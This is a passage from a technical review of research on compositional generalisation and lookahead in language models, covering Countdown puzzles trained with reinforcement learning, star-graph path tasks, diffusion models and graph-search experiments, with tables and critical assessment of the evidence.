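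Zhang and Chen confirmed part of the explanation by removing one training target. In the version that had failed completely, they stopped training the network to predict the word that follows the description of the bridge. Its peak accuracy rose from zero to between 81% and 98%, although it later fell again. The version that had partly succeeded could still recall both facts while its accuracy was falling, and only the second step of the chain got worse. These networks are very small, with about 3.4 million weights, but the results show that success under answer-only training may not carry over to the way language models learn.

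### What a network can learn from parts

Training data usually allow several solutions, and only some work on new combinations, as with the network that memorised two-step answers before it learned to chain. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) works out mathematically which solution a kernel model finds. A kernel model turns its input into a fixed set of features and learns only how much weight to give each one. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel models under some conditions.

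In their theory, each input consists of parts, such as a colour and a shape, and the features of two inputs are more alike the more parts they share. For an input with parts a and b that occurred together in training, the model's output has the form

f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)

The last term is a value for that particular pair. A new pair has no such value, so the model can only add up f₁(a) and f₂(b). When an input has more than two parts, the model can also add values for any smaller group of those parts that occurred together in training. The model can therefore generalise only on tasks whose answers it can express as such a sum.

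Adding two numbers is a task of this kind, but deciding whether two items belong to the same group is not. Suppose that A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and that the model has to infer this from other pairs. It should give a positive output for the pairs AC and DF and a negative one for AF and DC. But the outputs for AC and DF add up to

f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F)

and so do the outputs for AF and DC. The same total can't be both positive and negative, so the model must get at least one of the four pairs wrong.

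Even when a sum would solve the task, the model may not find the right one. One cause is what Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorisation leak. Suppose a model has to add two symbols that stand for whole numbers from −4 to 4, and that every training example includes the symbol for 0. The model fits these examples perfectly, but it attributes part of each answer to the particular pair instead of the two numbers. That part is missing for a new pair, so the model's answer is the true sum multiplied by

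m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of symbols that appear with every other symbol in training. S measures how strongly the features represent single numbers as opposed to pairs, and is 0.5 if they don't represent pairs at all. With p = 1 and S = 0.4, m is two thirds, so the model outputs 4.7 for 3 + 4. If training also includes every pair with a −1 or a 1, p is 3 and the output rises to 6.0. The output would be exactly 7 only if S were 0.5.

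The other cause is shortcut bias. Imagine a sorting task in which a cue tells the model whether to go by colour or by shape. Red objects and circles belong on the left, blue objects and squares on the right. The training data contain every combination except blue circles:

| Cue | Red circle | Red square | Blue square | Blue circle (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Left | Left | Right | Right |
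| Shape | Left | Right | Right | Left |

A model that ignores the objects and answers "left" for the colour cue and "right" for the shape cue gets two thirds of the training examples right, and it can memorise the rest. This shortcut is always wrong on blue circles.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found both effects in ordinary deep networks trained on pairs of images. The networks' sums were too small, but they came closer to the correct values when training included more combinations. On a larger version of the sorting task, the networks did worse than chance when training left out the whole critical group of combinations, but better than chance when it left out only some of them. The theory explains less about chaining than about recombination, because a kernel model's features are fixed before training, while a deep network can learn to form an intermediate result such as Michelle and use it in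 a second look-up. But it does show that a network can represent every part separately and still fail on new combinations because of which combinations it was trained on.

### Examples mistaken for the whole task

Examples of the separate skills can also mislead a model when it learns them from the prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, gave 12 open language models prompts containing worked examples of two simple skills and a few examples of the two combined, all in random order. In one task, a star before two words meant "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them meant "swap their order". The correct answer to "* Rich Humble #" is therefore "Proud Poor".

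More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the single skills generally made the models worse at combining them. For the 13-billion-weight version of Llama, raising the number of examples of each skill from 2 to 30 lowered average accuracy by 7.5%. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of that operation. They seem to have treated each example of a single skill as a possible pattern for the whole problem. They matched examples to the question mainly by the symbols, and a question with both symbols resembles the examples of each skill as well as those of the combined task.

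Showing the intermediate step in the combined examples did not reliably solve this. Given "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step. It should then have only swapped the two words, but it also replaced them with their opposites again, giving "Respect Grow". With 30 examples of each skill and two of the combined task, showing the intermediate step raised average accuracy for seven models and lowered it for five.

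Liu and colleagues then labelled the steps. An example of the swap alone now had question marks for step 1 and its words under steps 2 and 3, so it looked like a combined example with a piece missing. This gave the best results for 10 of the 12 models. Mistral's 8x7B model, for instance, scored 71.2% without written steps, 77.6% with ordinary steps and 87.5% with labelled ones. The labels showed where in the sequence each skill belonged, which the models had often failed to work out. The largest models tested had about 70 billion weights, and Liu and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.

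## What is the lookahead bottleneck, and how strong is the evidence for it?

When a model writes an expression, it may have to write an operation before it has produced the part that the operation applies to. Park and colleagues call this difficulty the lookahead bottleneck, and they proposed it to explain how small language models learn the number puzzle Countdown. A related problem arises when a network looks up two facts in a single pass, because it may find the first too late to use it for the second.

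Suppose the numbers are 3, 3, 8 and 8 and the target is 24. One solution is

8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24

The bracket equals 1/3, and 8 divided by 1/3 is 24. When the model writes the first division sign, the only number it has written is 8. Dividing seems a poor way to get from 8 to 24, and it is right only because of the three-number expression in the bracket, which the model has not written yet.

Combining the same numbers in differently shaped expression trees can give other targets. In the table, the main operator is the one a person would carry out last.

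| Shape | Solution | Written before the main operator | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-heavy | 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24 | 8 | Three numbers that make 1/3 |
| Balanced | (8 − 3) × (8 − 3) = 25 | 8 − 3, which is 5 | Two numbers that make 5 |
| Left-heavy | (8 ÷ 8 + 3) × 3 = 12 | 8 ÷ 8 + 3, which is 4 | The number 3 |

In the left-heavy solution, the model finishes the complicated part before it has to choose the main operator. By then it has made 4, has a 3 left, and needs 12. The right-heavy solution is the same size and also has a depth of 3, so if models find it harder, neither size nor depth can be the reason. The balanced solution has a depth of only 2, which alone may make it the easiest of the three.

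### From expressions to patterns

With four numbers in a fixed order, there are five ways to place the brackets and 4³ ways to choose the operators, which makes 320 expressions. Park and colleagues reduce these to 96 patterns by putting them into a standard form. Their rules remove unnecessary brackets and replace subtraction and division with addition and multiplication where possible, so A−(B−C) becomes A+C−B. They also put the larger operand of a sum or product first, so 9×(3+2) counts as (3+2)×9. Three numbers give 18 patterns, five give 558 and six give 3,494.

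Because of the rule about larger operands, a pattern can be right-heavy only if its main operator is subtraction or division, which are also the hardest operators for models. For the smallest model, average precision (the share of a pattern's uses that are correct) was 0.90 when the main operator was multiplication, 0.86 for addition, 0.83 for subtraction and 0.75 for division. Comparing all right-heavy patterns with all left-heavy ones would therefore mix up the effects of shape and operator, so a fair test has to compare the two shapes under the same operator.

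Park and colleagues repeated their analysis with the rule reversed, so that the larger operand came second, and again with no rules. The order of difficulty stayed the same, but neither version fully separates shape from operator. Under the reversed rule, (3+2)×9 counts as right-heavy even if the model wrote the larger operand first. Without any rules, a shape can score badly just because the model usually writes the same calculation another way.

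The rules also give the right-heavy label to some patterns that don't pose the lookahead problem. For example, they turn A−(B/C+D) into A−B/C−D, which the paper lists as right-heavy. But a model can write this by subtracting B/C and then D, without planning a three-number part in advance.

### Training on a balanced set of puzzles

Existing Countdown data were unsuitable for comparing shapes. In a sample of 10,000 puzzles from a popular dataset by Jiayi Pan and colleagues, 18 of the 114 three- and four-number patterns solved none of the puzzles. Two other puzzle generators rejected any solution with a fraction as an intermediate result, which rules out 8÷(3−8÷3).

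Park and colleagues therefore started from the patterns. For each one, they drew random numbers from 1 to 99 and kept the puzzle if the result was also a whole number from 1 to 99. They collected 4,000 puzzles for each of 99 patterns. The other 15 yielded fewer, with only 188 for A×B×C×D, but leaving these patterns out did not change the order of difficulty. Since most patterns were equally common in training, a difference in difficulty between shapes is unlikely to come from how often the model saw them.

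They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on 418,619 puzzles, using GRPO. The models received a reward of 0.1 for the right format and up to 0.9 for a correct answer, but no worked solutions. The two smaller models often learned to earn the 0.1 by answering in the right format without reasoning, and some runs never got past this shortcut. It was easier to get past when training started with 16 attempts per puzzle for the 1.5B model and eight for the 3B model, instead of the usual four.

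The mix of training puzzles also mattered. All three runs of the 1.5B model escaped the shortcut when training used a random half of the patterns, but none of three runs did when it left out only the right-heavy patterns, even though well over half of the patterns remained. Park and colleagues suggest that without hard puzzles a model rarely makes the unusual, successful attempts it could learn from. Three runs per condition are too few to be sure, but the right-heavy puzzles may have helped even though models solved them less reliably.

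### Larger puzzles and missing patterns

The trained models solved some puzzles with more numbers than any in training. The table gives the results as percentages. The 7B model's results are from its best checkpoint (a version saved just before its training reward began to fall), and the smaller models' results are from the end of training.

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five numbers, pass@32 | 68% | 68% | 75% |
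| Five numbers, average accuracy | 36% | 39% | 46% |
| Six numbers, pass@32 | 41% | 45% | 45% |
| Six numbers, average accuracy | 10% | 18% | 17% |

Before training, no model solved more than 8% of five-number puzzles or 2% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts (pass@32). The length generalisation is clear but unreliable, since the models got all 32 attempts right on at most 2% of six-number puzzles.

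To test recombination with A/B+C, Park and colleagues trained the 1.5B model without that pattern and without 14 four-number patterns from which it could have learned the same combination. Six of these contain A/B+C directly, as (A/B+C)×D does. The other eight reduce to it after one step. In A/(B+C)+D, for example, working out B+C leaves one number divided by another, plus a third.

They then compared the model before and after reinforcement learning, giving it 1,024 attempts at each of ten test puzzles per pattern. The table shows, for some of the missing patterns, how often the model used each one correctly on the puzzles built for it.

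| Missing pattern | Shape according to the paper | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B+C | Three numbers | 127 | 5,631 |
| A/B+C/D | Balanced | 24 | 7,159 |
| A−B/C−D | Right-heavy | 27 | 5,078 |
| A/B+C+D | Left-heavy | 13 | 1,318 |
| A/(B/C+D) | Right-heavy | 0 | 438 |
| (A/B+C)×D | Left-heavy | 4 | 147 |
| (A/B+C)/D | Left-heavy | 0 | 21 |

The model learned to produce every missing pattern, and it produced the three-number pattern before the four-number patterns that depend on it. Park and colleagues conclude that the model reuses parts it has learned instead of matching whole templates. They say the model had zero training exposure to the missing patterns, which is strictly true only if none of the remaining training puzzles can be solved with one. The base model also occasionally produced A/B+C before reinforcement learning, so that pattern was not entirely new to it.

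The balanced patterns recovered best, but right-heavy patterns did not recover worse than left-heavy ones. A−B/C−D did well, perhaps because it doesn't require much lookahead. But A/(B/C+D) does require lookahead, and the model used it correctly about twenty times as often as the left-heavy (A/B+C)/D. These counts are not success rates, since some puzzles may have other solutions, but they do not fit a simple rule that right-heavy patterns are harder.

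Recombination also worked when Park and colleagues removed a random half of all patterns. On four-number puzzles, the 1.5B model averaged 68% accuracy and the 3B model 69%. The smaller model used 96% of patterns at least once in its answers, and the larger model used 99%.

### How large is the gap between left and right?

The main evidence for the lookahead bottleneck is the difference between shapes on four-number puzzles. The table gives average precision under the two operators that allow all three shapes. The figures after ± are standard deviations across training runs.

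| Main operator and shape | 1.5B | 3B | 7B, best checkpoint | 7B, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus, balanced | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.89 ± 0.00 | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 0.86 ± 0.10 |
| Minus, left-heavy | 0.81 ± 0.13 | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.84 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.12 |
| Minus, right-heavy | 0.73 ± 0.00 | 0.76 ± 0.09 | 0.86 ± 0.12 | 0.82 ± 0.10 |
| Divide, balanced | 0.88 ± 0.10 | 0.85 ± 0.00 | 0.91 ± 0.07 | 0.89 ± 0.14 |
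| Divide, left-heavy | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.05 |
| Divide, right-heavy | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.12 | 0.80 ± 0.17 | 0.80 ± 0.05 |

Balanced patterns have the highest precision in every column under both operators. The difference between left-heavy and right-heavy patterns is much less consistent. In the 1.5B model, right-heavy division patterns are 16 points behind left-heavy ones. In the 3B model, the gap is one or two points. In the 7B model, right-heavy subtraction is slightly ahead of left-heavy subtraction at the best checkpoint and ten points ahead at the end of training.

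Each number is based on little data. The averages leave out failed runs, and the paper plots only two successful runs for each of the smaller models and three for the 7B model. A standard deviation from two runs is very uncertain. Only nine of the 96 patterns are relevant, in that they divide one number by a three-number sum or difference, and each has ten test puzzles.

The order in which models learn the patterns is stronger evidence. Park and colleagues tracked during training how many patterns of each shape a model could use with high precision. In their plots, models mastered balanced patterns most readily, then left-heavy ones, then right-heavy ones. They report this order for all three sizes of Qwen2.5, for Qwen3-1.7B, and for Llama-3.2-3B after brief supervised practice with the answer format. It also appeared on five-number puzzles and with stricter and looser definitions of mastery.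 The evidence that right-heavy patterns take longer to learn is therefore stronger than the evidence that they remain harder after training.

### Writing the operator before both operands

A right-heavy solution might also be hard for reasons unrelated to writing order. The example with 24 requires calculating with thirds, which could be hard in any notation. To separate these explanations, Park and colleagues changed the notation but kept the same puzzles.

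In prefix notation, each operator comes before both of its operands, so the solution becomes

div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3)))

In prefix notation, a left-heavy solution requires the same early commitment as a right-heavy one. For (8÷8+3)×3, the model has to begin with "mul", before writing what it will multiply. If lookahead causes the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy solutions, prefix notation should close it, but if the arithmetic causes the gap, changing the notation should make little difference.

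Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with functions such as "div" and "sub". The gap between left-heavy and right-heavy patterns mostly disappeared, while balanced patterns were still the easiest. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because only the notation for the calculations changed. The results also suggest that the advantage of balanced patterns has a separate cause, probably their smaller depth.

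The result still needs repeating, because it comes from a single model. With ordinary notation, that model size had almost no gap in final precision, so the result depends on how the learning curves compare. Function names and commas are also less familiar in arithmetic than ordinary signs, which may have affected some shapes more than others.

The prompt asked the models to show their work before answering, so they may have done any lookahead there, finding the parts of a solution in a different order from the one in the final answer. For example, a model could first write that 3 − 8÷3 is 1/3, then work out that 8 divided by 1/3 is 24, and copy the solution into its answer. It would already have the bracket's value before writing the main division sign.

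The bottleneck should therefore matter mainly for models that guess whole expressions and check them one by one. The base models did this, trying one random expression after another until they ran out of space. If the trained models still worked mostly by guessing, each guess would involve choosing an operator early. A model that searched from the inside outwards, or backwards from the target, could avoid most of the problem while still writing from left to right.

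### The opposite order with supervised training

Park and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model on the same puzzles with supervised fine-tuning. In one version, the model learned to write only the correct expression. In the other, it learned to write a few random expressions, marked as incorrect, before the correct one. The researchers made these attempts random to avoid teaching the model a search strategy they had designed.

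| Training of the 1.5B model | Pass@32, three numbers | Pass@32, four numbers | Pass@32, five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers only | 92% | 82% | 33% |
| Supervised, with random attempts | 59% | 25% | 4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The model that learned from answers alone mastered right-heavy four-number patterns first, then left-heavy ones, then balanced ones, which is the reverse of the order for models trained with reinforcement learning. On five-number puzzles, however, it produced the widest range of patterns for balanced shapes and the narrowest for right-heavy ones, as the reinforcement learning models did. Park and colleagues conclude that the usual order of mastery comes from reinforcement learning, not the dataset.

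This conclusion rests on one run for each version. The supervised model did not reliably learn most four-number patterns, so Park and colleagues lowered the threshold for mastery to 50% precision to see any order. Patterns that a model gets right half the time may not reach higher precision in the same order.

If the reversal is real, it is a problem for the paper's broader claim that the lookahead bottleneck is a fundamental barrier for autoregressive models. The supervised model is also autoregressive and writes the same expressions from left to right, so writing order alone can't explain why models master right-heavy patterns last under one training method and first under another.

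The difference may come from how the two methods provide examples. In supervised training, the model is shown the correct division sign and the bracket after it, whether or not it would have chosen them. In reinforcement learning, it has to produce both itself to receive the reward for a correct answer. If it chooses the right operator in 10% of attempts and then completes the bracket correctly in 10% of those, only 1% of attempts succeed. With four attempts per puzzle, about 96% of puzzles would produce no success, so the model would get very little information about how to solve them.

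On this account, right-heavy solutions are hard to discover but not especially hard to write once a model has learned them. That would fit the 7B results, where the gap in precision had closed or reversed for subtraction. The experiments don't test this explanation directly, but researchers could do so by giving models a few correct right-heavy solutions before reinforcement learning and checking whether the gap disappears.

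### Proofs with two parts

To see whether the same difficulty occurs outside arithmetic, Park and colleagues looked at proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics. To prove that one statement is true if and only if another is, one can start with the tactic "constructor", which splits the task into two parts, one for each direction. Park and colleagues counted the tactics in each part. They called a proof left-heavy if at least 60% were in the first part, right-heavy if at most 40% were, and balanced otherwise.

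Park and colleagues applied this measure to Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a theorem-proving model trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Goedel-Prover-V2*). They sampled 32 proofs for each of 235 questions, of which 100 came from the supervised training data and 135 were new. In the table, the shares for the reference proofs come from how many questions they chose for each shape.

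| Proofs | Balanced | Left-heavy | Right-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training data | 51% | 14% | 35% |
| Final model, questions from that data | 56% | 16% | 29% |
| Reference proofs for the new questions | 32% | 34% | 34% |
| Final model, new questions | 68% | 19% | 13% |

The final model wrote fewer right-heavy proofs than the training data contained. Park and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reinforcement learning favoured the shapes that were easier to get right. Compared with the reference proofs for the new questions, however, the model's share of left-heavy proofs was 15 percentage points lower and its share of right-heavy proofs was 21 points lower, so the main change was towards balanced proofs.

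The model from before reinforcement learning was also unavailable, and the training data are a weak substitute for it. A different model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, wrote the initial training proofs. Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned their model in several rounds, averaged its weights with those of an earlier version, applied reinforcement learning, and averaged the weights again. Any of these steps could have changed the shapes of the proofs.

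The length limit may also have affected the counts. Park and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per attempt, while Lin and colleagues allowed 30,000 in their own evaluation. Park and colleagues discarded outputs without a readable proof, so long attempts may be missing. If the missing attempts were more often unbalanced, the remaining proofs would look more balanced than the model's full output.

A more basic problem is that "constructor" comes before both parts of the proof, like an operator in prefix notation, so the model commits to it equally early whether the longer part comes first or second. The lookahead hypothesis therefore gives no reason to expect right-heavy proofs to be harder than left-heavy ones. Even if reinforcement learning did reduce the number of right-heavy proofs, the cause would probably be something else, such as mistakes that accumulate before a long second part. Park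 and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and acknowledge that they couldn't rule out other causes.

### Putting expression trees into words

Some independent evidence suggests that right-heavy expressions are harder to communicate. In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) had one model turn an arithmetic expression into a word problem without mathematical symbols, and another recover the expression from the words. They tested 16 models on 2,450 expressions with two to eight operators and switched off any extended reasoning.

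Among trees with the same number of operators and the same depth, those that leaned further to the right tended to have lower accuracy. The correlation was −0.148, so lean accounted for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. With two operators, the models communicated 60.8% of left-heavy expressions correctly and 59.7% of right-heavy ones. The number of operations whose right operand is itself an operation had a stronger correlation with accuracy, −0.48. But that comparison controlled only for depth, and trees with more operators tend to have more of these operations, so the result partly reflects tree size.

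This task requires less planning than Countdown because the model receives the whole expression and doesn't have to find the operators itself. Suau and colleagues think right-heavy trees are harder because a writer has to leave one calculation unfinished while describing another. A left-heavy expression such as ((A+B)×C)−D can be told as a story in order, by adding B to A, multiplying by C, then subtracting D.

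But a model can also rearrange a right-heavy expression. Given C−F×(F−(7+F+D)), GPT-5 wrote a word problem about a basketball game, starting with the innermost sum and working outwards, and it recovered an equivalent expression from the text. This order avoids the unfinished calculation while the model still writes from left to right. The small overall correlation also averages over models with as few as 0.6 billion weights, so it is not evidence that the strongest models have much trouble with right-heavy trees.

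Older networks also had more trouble with right-branching structures. *On learning an interpreted language with recurrent models* (2018) found that an LSTM did better on phrases like "John's father" than on phrases like "the father of John". The GRU that Hupkes and colleagues tested had similar trouble with arithmetic. Those networks read the structures, so they had to store unfinished parts but didn't have to choose an operator in advance. Worse performance on right-branching structures is therefore not by itself a sign of a lookahead bottleneck.

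In Countdown, small models trained with reinforcement learning tend to master right-heavy patterns later than left-heavy ones of the same depth, and the prefix experiment suggests that writing order is part of the reason. This evidence does not establish a fundamental barrier. It is uncertain whether the difference remains after training, even at seven billion weights, and the experiments did not test the much larger reasoning models of 2026.

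## Does the lookahead problem come from writing order, training or the model?

When a model has to write an operation before the part it applies to, the difficulty could have three sources. The writing order may force the decision too early, training may give the model too little useful feedback on that decision, or the network may be unable to work out the plan in the computation it does before each token. These explanations are hard to separate in Countdown because every puzzle also requires arithmetic and a search through many expressions. They are easier to separate in a task with no arithmetic and only one real decision.

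### A star with five arms

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed such a task. Several arms leave one centre, and the model has to write the route from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. Here is an example with five arms:

```
     → 56 → 12 → 33 → 5
     → 21 →  3 → 48 → 90
 7   → 64 → 80 → 17 → 29
     →  9 → 71 → 42 → 38
     → 85 → 26 → 60 → 14
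```

The model receives the 20 connections in random order, such as 17→29 and 7→56, rather than grouped into arms like this, followed by the start (7) and the goal (29). The correct answer is 7, 64, 80, 17, 29. A person could find it by working backwards, because only one connection leads to 29, only one leads to 17, and so on.

Language models normally learn by teacher forcing. At every position in a training answer, the model receives the correct tokens up to that point and predicts the next one. To predict the third token here, it receives 7 and 64, so it only has to find the connection that begins with 64. It can find 17 after 80 and 29 after 17 in the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

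The cheat doesn't work for 64, because five connections begin with 7. To choose the right one, the model has to trace the arm back from 29 through three look-ups, to 17, 80 and 64. Once the model uses the cheat to predict the other tokens, it can learn to do this only from its predictions of 64. A network that can trace the arm back only as far as 80 predicts 64 no better than one that has learned nothing, so it gets no feedback for partial progress. If it had ten candidate operations for each look-up, only one combination in 1,000 would improve its score. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the search would be much shorter for a network that tended to repeat one operation, since all the look-ups here are alike.

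Three networks were trained on 200,000 examples: GPT-Mini, a small transformer with no pretraining; GPT-2 Large, a pretrained transformer; and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs. The table shows how many complete routes each network got right on graphs with five arms.

| Network | Normal training | Reversed answers | No correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
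| GPT-Mini | 19.1% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Mamba | 20.2% | 99.1% | 0% |

With normal training, all three did about as well as picking an arm at random. But when given a randomly chosen first node, they followed that node's arm to its end almost every time, which shows they had learned the cheat. Nearly all the errors happen at the first choice, so compounding errors can't explain the failure.

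The easy tokens do harm only indirectly. GPT-2 Large still got just 18.9% right when it had to learn only the first node after the centre, with the rest of the route removed from the answer. The rest of the route could have helped the network learn to trace an arm, but the network learns only the cheat from it.

Reversed answers begin with the goal, as in 29, 17, 80, 64, 7. The network then needs only one look-up per token, and all three networks learned the task. Order therefore matters, but this result doesn't establish why the normal order fails, because the reversed task requires no planning.

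For the last column, the experimenters replaced the correct prefix with identical placeholder tokens, so the network had to predict the whole route from the graph alone. It had no more information for predicting the first node than in normal training, yet GPT-2 Large got 99% of routes right. It learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, which suggests that it worked backwards from the goal. GPT-2 Large could therefore compute the route before producing the first node, but normal training had failed to teach it to. The method is unreliable, however. The other two networks could not fit the training data, and GPT-2 Large also failed on graphs with 20 arms, or with two arms of about 20 nodes.

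Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens in story writing, where an author has to plan the resolution before writing the conflict, but they did not test this. In their tests on three-digit addition, a network trained without the correct prefix needed fewer examples than a normally trained network, but more than a network that wrote the digits in reverse.

### Adding easier cases to training

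Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* and proved that weights that solve the task exist even for a decoder-only transformer, so the failure does not come from a basic inability of transformers. In the experiments, however, the decoder-only model never learned the task when the connections were shuffled. An encoder, in which each token can also use later tokens, succeeded in nearly every run with two to five arms. It needed extra layers, as well as training batches that showed the same graph with different goals, which made it harder to fit the data with accidental patterns.

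*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) reports several small changes that let a decoder-only model learn the task under teacher forcing. One was to let the goal in a training example be any node of the arm instead of only the last. In the star above, goal 80 is one look-up away from 64, goal 17 is two away, and goal 29 is three away. Each case adds one look-up to the one before, so partial progress improves the score. Mixing arms of different lengths also worked, probably for the same reason. The cheat was still available in both experiments, so it doesn't necessarily prevent learning.

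Frydenlund concludes that the original task is hard because its training data hide the intermediate steps, and that next-token training is not generally at fault. The evidence supports this for small graphs. Every method failed as the arms became longer or more numerous, and success also depended on the set-up. With settings close to Bachmann and Nagarajan's, allowing any node as the goal worked in only three of 20 runs.

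These networks may struggle with following a path without writing down its steps, rather than with planning. In another experiment, the model had to write the first and last node of every arm before it gave its answer. It learned to list the first nodes but not to match them with the right last nodes, and only four of 80 runs succeeded. This step requires no choice between arms, but the model must follow each arm through several connections it hasn't written down. The failure therefore resembles the one on two-step questions, such as when Barack's wife was born.

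Teacher forcing doesn't easily explain the Countdown results either. Park and colleagues found that models mastered right-heavy patterns last under reinforcement learning, which doesn't supply correct prefixes. In their supervised run, which did, the model mastered them first.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Training can reward lookahead without changing the order of writing. In one of Frydenlund's experiments, the model had to rank the remaining nodes of the route at every position, from nearest to farthest, followed by nodes from other arms. It learned small star graphs this way while still writing from left to right. Like the results with placeholder tokens, this suggests that the problem lies in training.

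Discrete diffusion models change both the training and the order of writing. Training hides randomly chosen tokens in answers, and the model learns to restore them from the tokens that remain on either side. To produce an answer, the model starts with all tokens hidden and fills them in over several rounds, beginning with those it predicts most confidently.

*Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of model using 500,000 generated Countdown puzzles. Each solution was a series of equations, such as 97−38=59, 59−17=42, 42÷3=14, so no model had to write an outer operation before an inner one.

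| Model | Weights | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, from scratch | 85 million | 95.9% | 45.8% | 5.1% |
| Autoregressive, trained on written searches | 250 million | – | 54.2% | – |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | 13 billion | 96.5% | 51.1% | 7.4% |
| Diffusion | 85 million | 99.5% | 91.5% | 46.6% |

The autoregressive models did not do well even when writing from the inside out, so awkward notation cannot be the whole problem. The first step still depends on later ones, because 97−38 is a good start only if 59 turns out to be useful. On four-number puzzles, the autoregressive model made arithmetic mistakes in 0.2% of first equations, 7.2% of second equations and 48.9% of third equations. In one case, two badly chosen steps left it with 11 and 64, which cannot make the target of 87, and it finished with the false equation 11+64=87.

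The diffusion model still solved 75% of four-number puzzles when it had to fill in the whole answer in a single round, with no token written before any other. Most of its advantage over the autoregressive model of the same size therefore seems to come from its training, or from its use of context on both sides, rather than from writing order. Filling in the answer over several rounds accounts for the rest.

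Ye and colleagues also built a path-finding task in which they could vary how far ahead a model had to look to avoid a wrong turn. With 50,000 examples, a small autoregressive model succeeded only when it had to look at most one step ahead. Reversing the answers moved the difficulty to the other end of the path, so reversal, which worked so well on the star, is not a general fix. Larger models, up to 1.5 billion weights, did not solve every case, but a pretrained LLaMA with seven billion weights solved them all after fine-tuning. More data also helped the small model, but the amount it needed grew exponentially with the distance, so writing left to right made this task inefficient to learn but not impossible.

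Later work also favours models that don't commit to one token at a time. *LaDiR* (2025) applies diffusion to a hidden draft of the reasoning. On four-number Countdown, it beat a fine-tuned LLaMA model with eight billion weights by more than 25%. It also beat LLaDA, a general-purpose diffusion model, by more than 20%, so diffusion alone doesn't guarantee a good score. *Breaking Diffusion* (2026) reports success on the puzzles of Ye and colleagues with a model that drafts a complete answer in parallel and then refines it. These comparisons don't show how these models would compare with an autoregressive model that reasons at length before answering.

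### Learning to search a graph

Small transformers can also learn to search inside the network. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained them on varied graphs to predict only the next node on a path to the goal. The training signal was a single token, as in the experiment where GPT-2 Large learned nothing from the first node of the star. Yet a six-layer network became almost perfect when its training contained equal shares of short and long searches. It did badly on longer searches when trained on ordinary random graphs, most of which need to be searched only one or two steps ahead.

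The contrast with the star supports Frydenlund's view that easier cases make harder ones learnable. But the comparison isn't clean, because this network also trained on 883 million examples instead of 200,000, and its tokens could attend to later ones.

Saparov and colleagues then altered parts of the input and the attention pattern to find out how the network searched. For each node, the network kept a record of the other nodes reachable from it. Each layer merged these records, so the range of the search could double from one layer to the next. This is essentially the doubling method that Sanford and colleagues had built by hand, but the network had learned an imperfect version of it. After training on searches of up to 12 steps, it could manage 13 or 14 but no more.

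Larger graphs were also harder to learn, and the share of runs in which eight-layer networks mastered the training data fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Adding weights did not reduce how much training the networks needed. Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers will not learn to search robustly through standard training. That forecast is strong given that their networks mostly used vectors of only 16 numbers, and they concede that much larger models might behave differently.

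A network's limits can also affect what it learns from its data. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied how transformers learn to decide whether two points in a graph are connected, in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve this problem when the points are up to 3ᴸ steps apart, or 27 steps for three layers. If most training graphs are within this limit, the network learns the exact method. Graphs beyond the limit lead it to guess from the number of connections each point has. Removing the larger graphs from training led ordinary transformers to learn the exact method too. The explanations based on training and on the model are both partly right in this case, because the network's depth determines which training graphs lead it to guess.

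### Longer routes on familiar maps

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer transformers to find shortest routes on grid maps with some connections blocked. The models wrote each route as a series of compass directions, without reasoning first. The models got more than 90% of routes right on maps absent from the route training, but did much worse on routes longer than those in training. To check whether long routes contain more difficult parts, Tong and colleagues cut each one in two and asked the models for each half separately.

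| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves right | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route right | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Whole route right, if both halves are | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The halves got only slightly harder, but the models became much worse at producing the whole route. Tong and colleagues attribute this to instability when a model applies a learned rule many times in a row. Lookahead may also contribute, because the question about each half names the point where the halves meet, while in the full problem the model must choose its first steps without knowing that point. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

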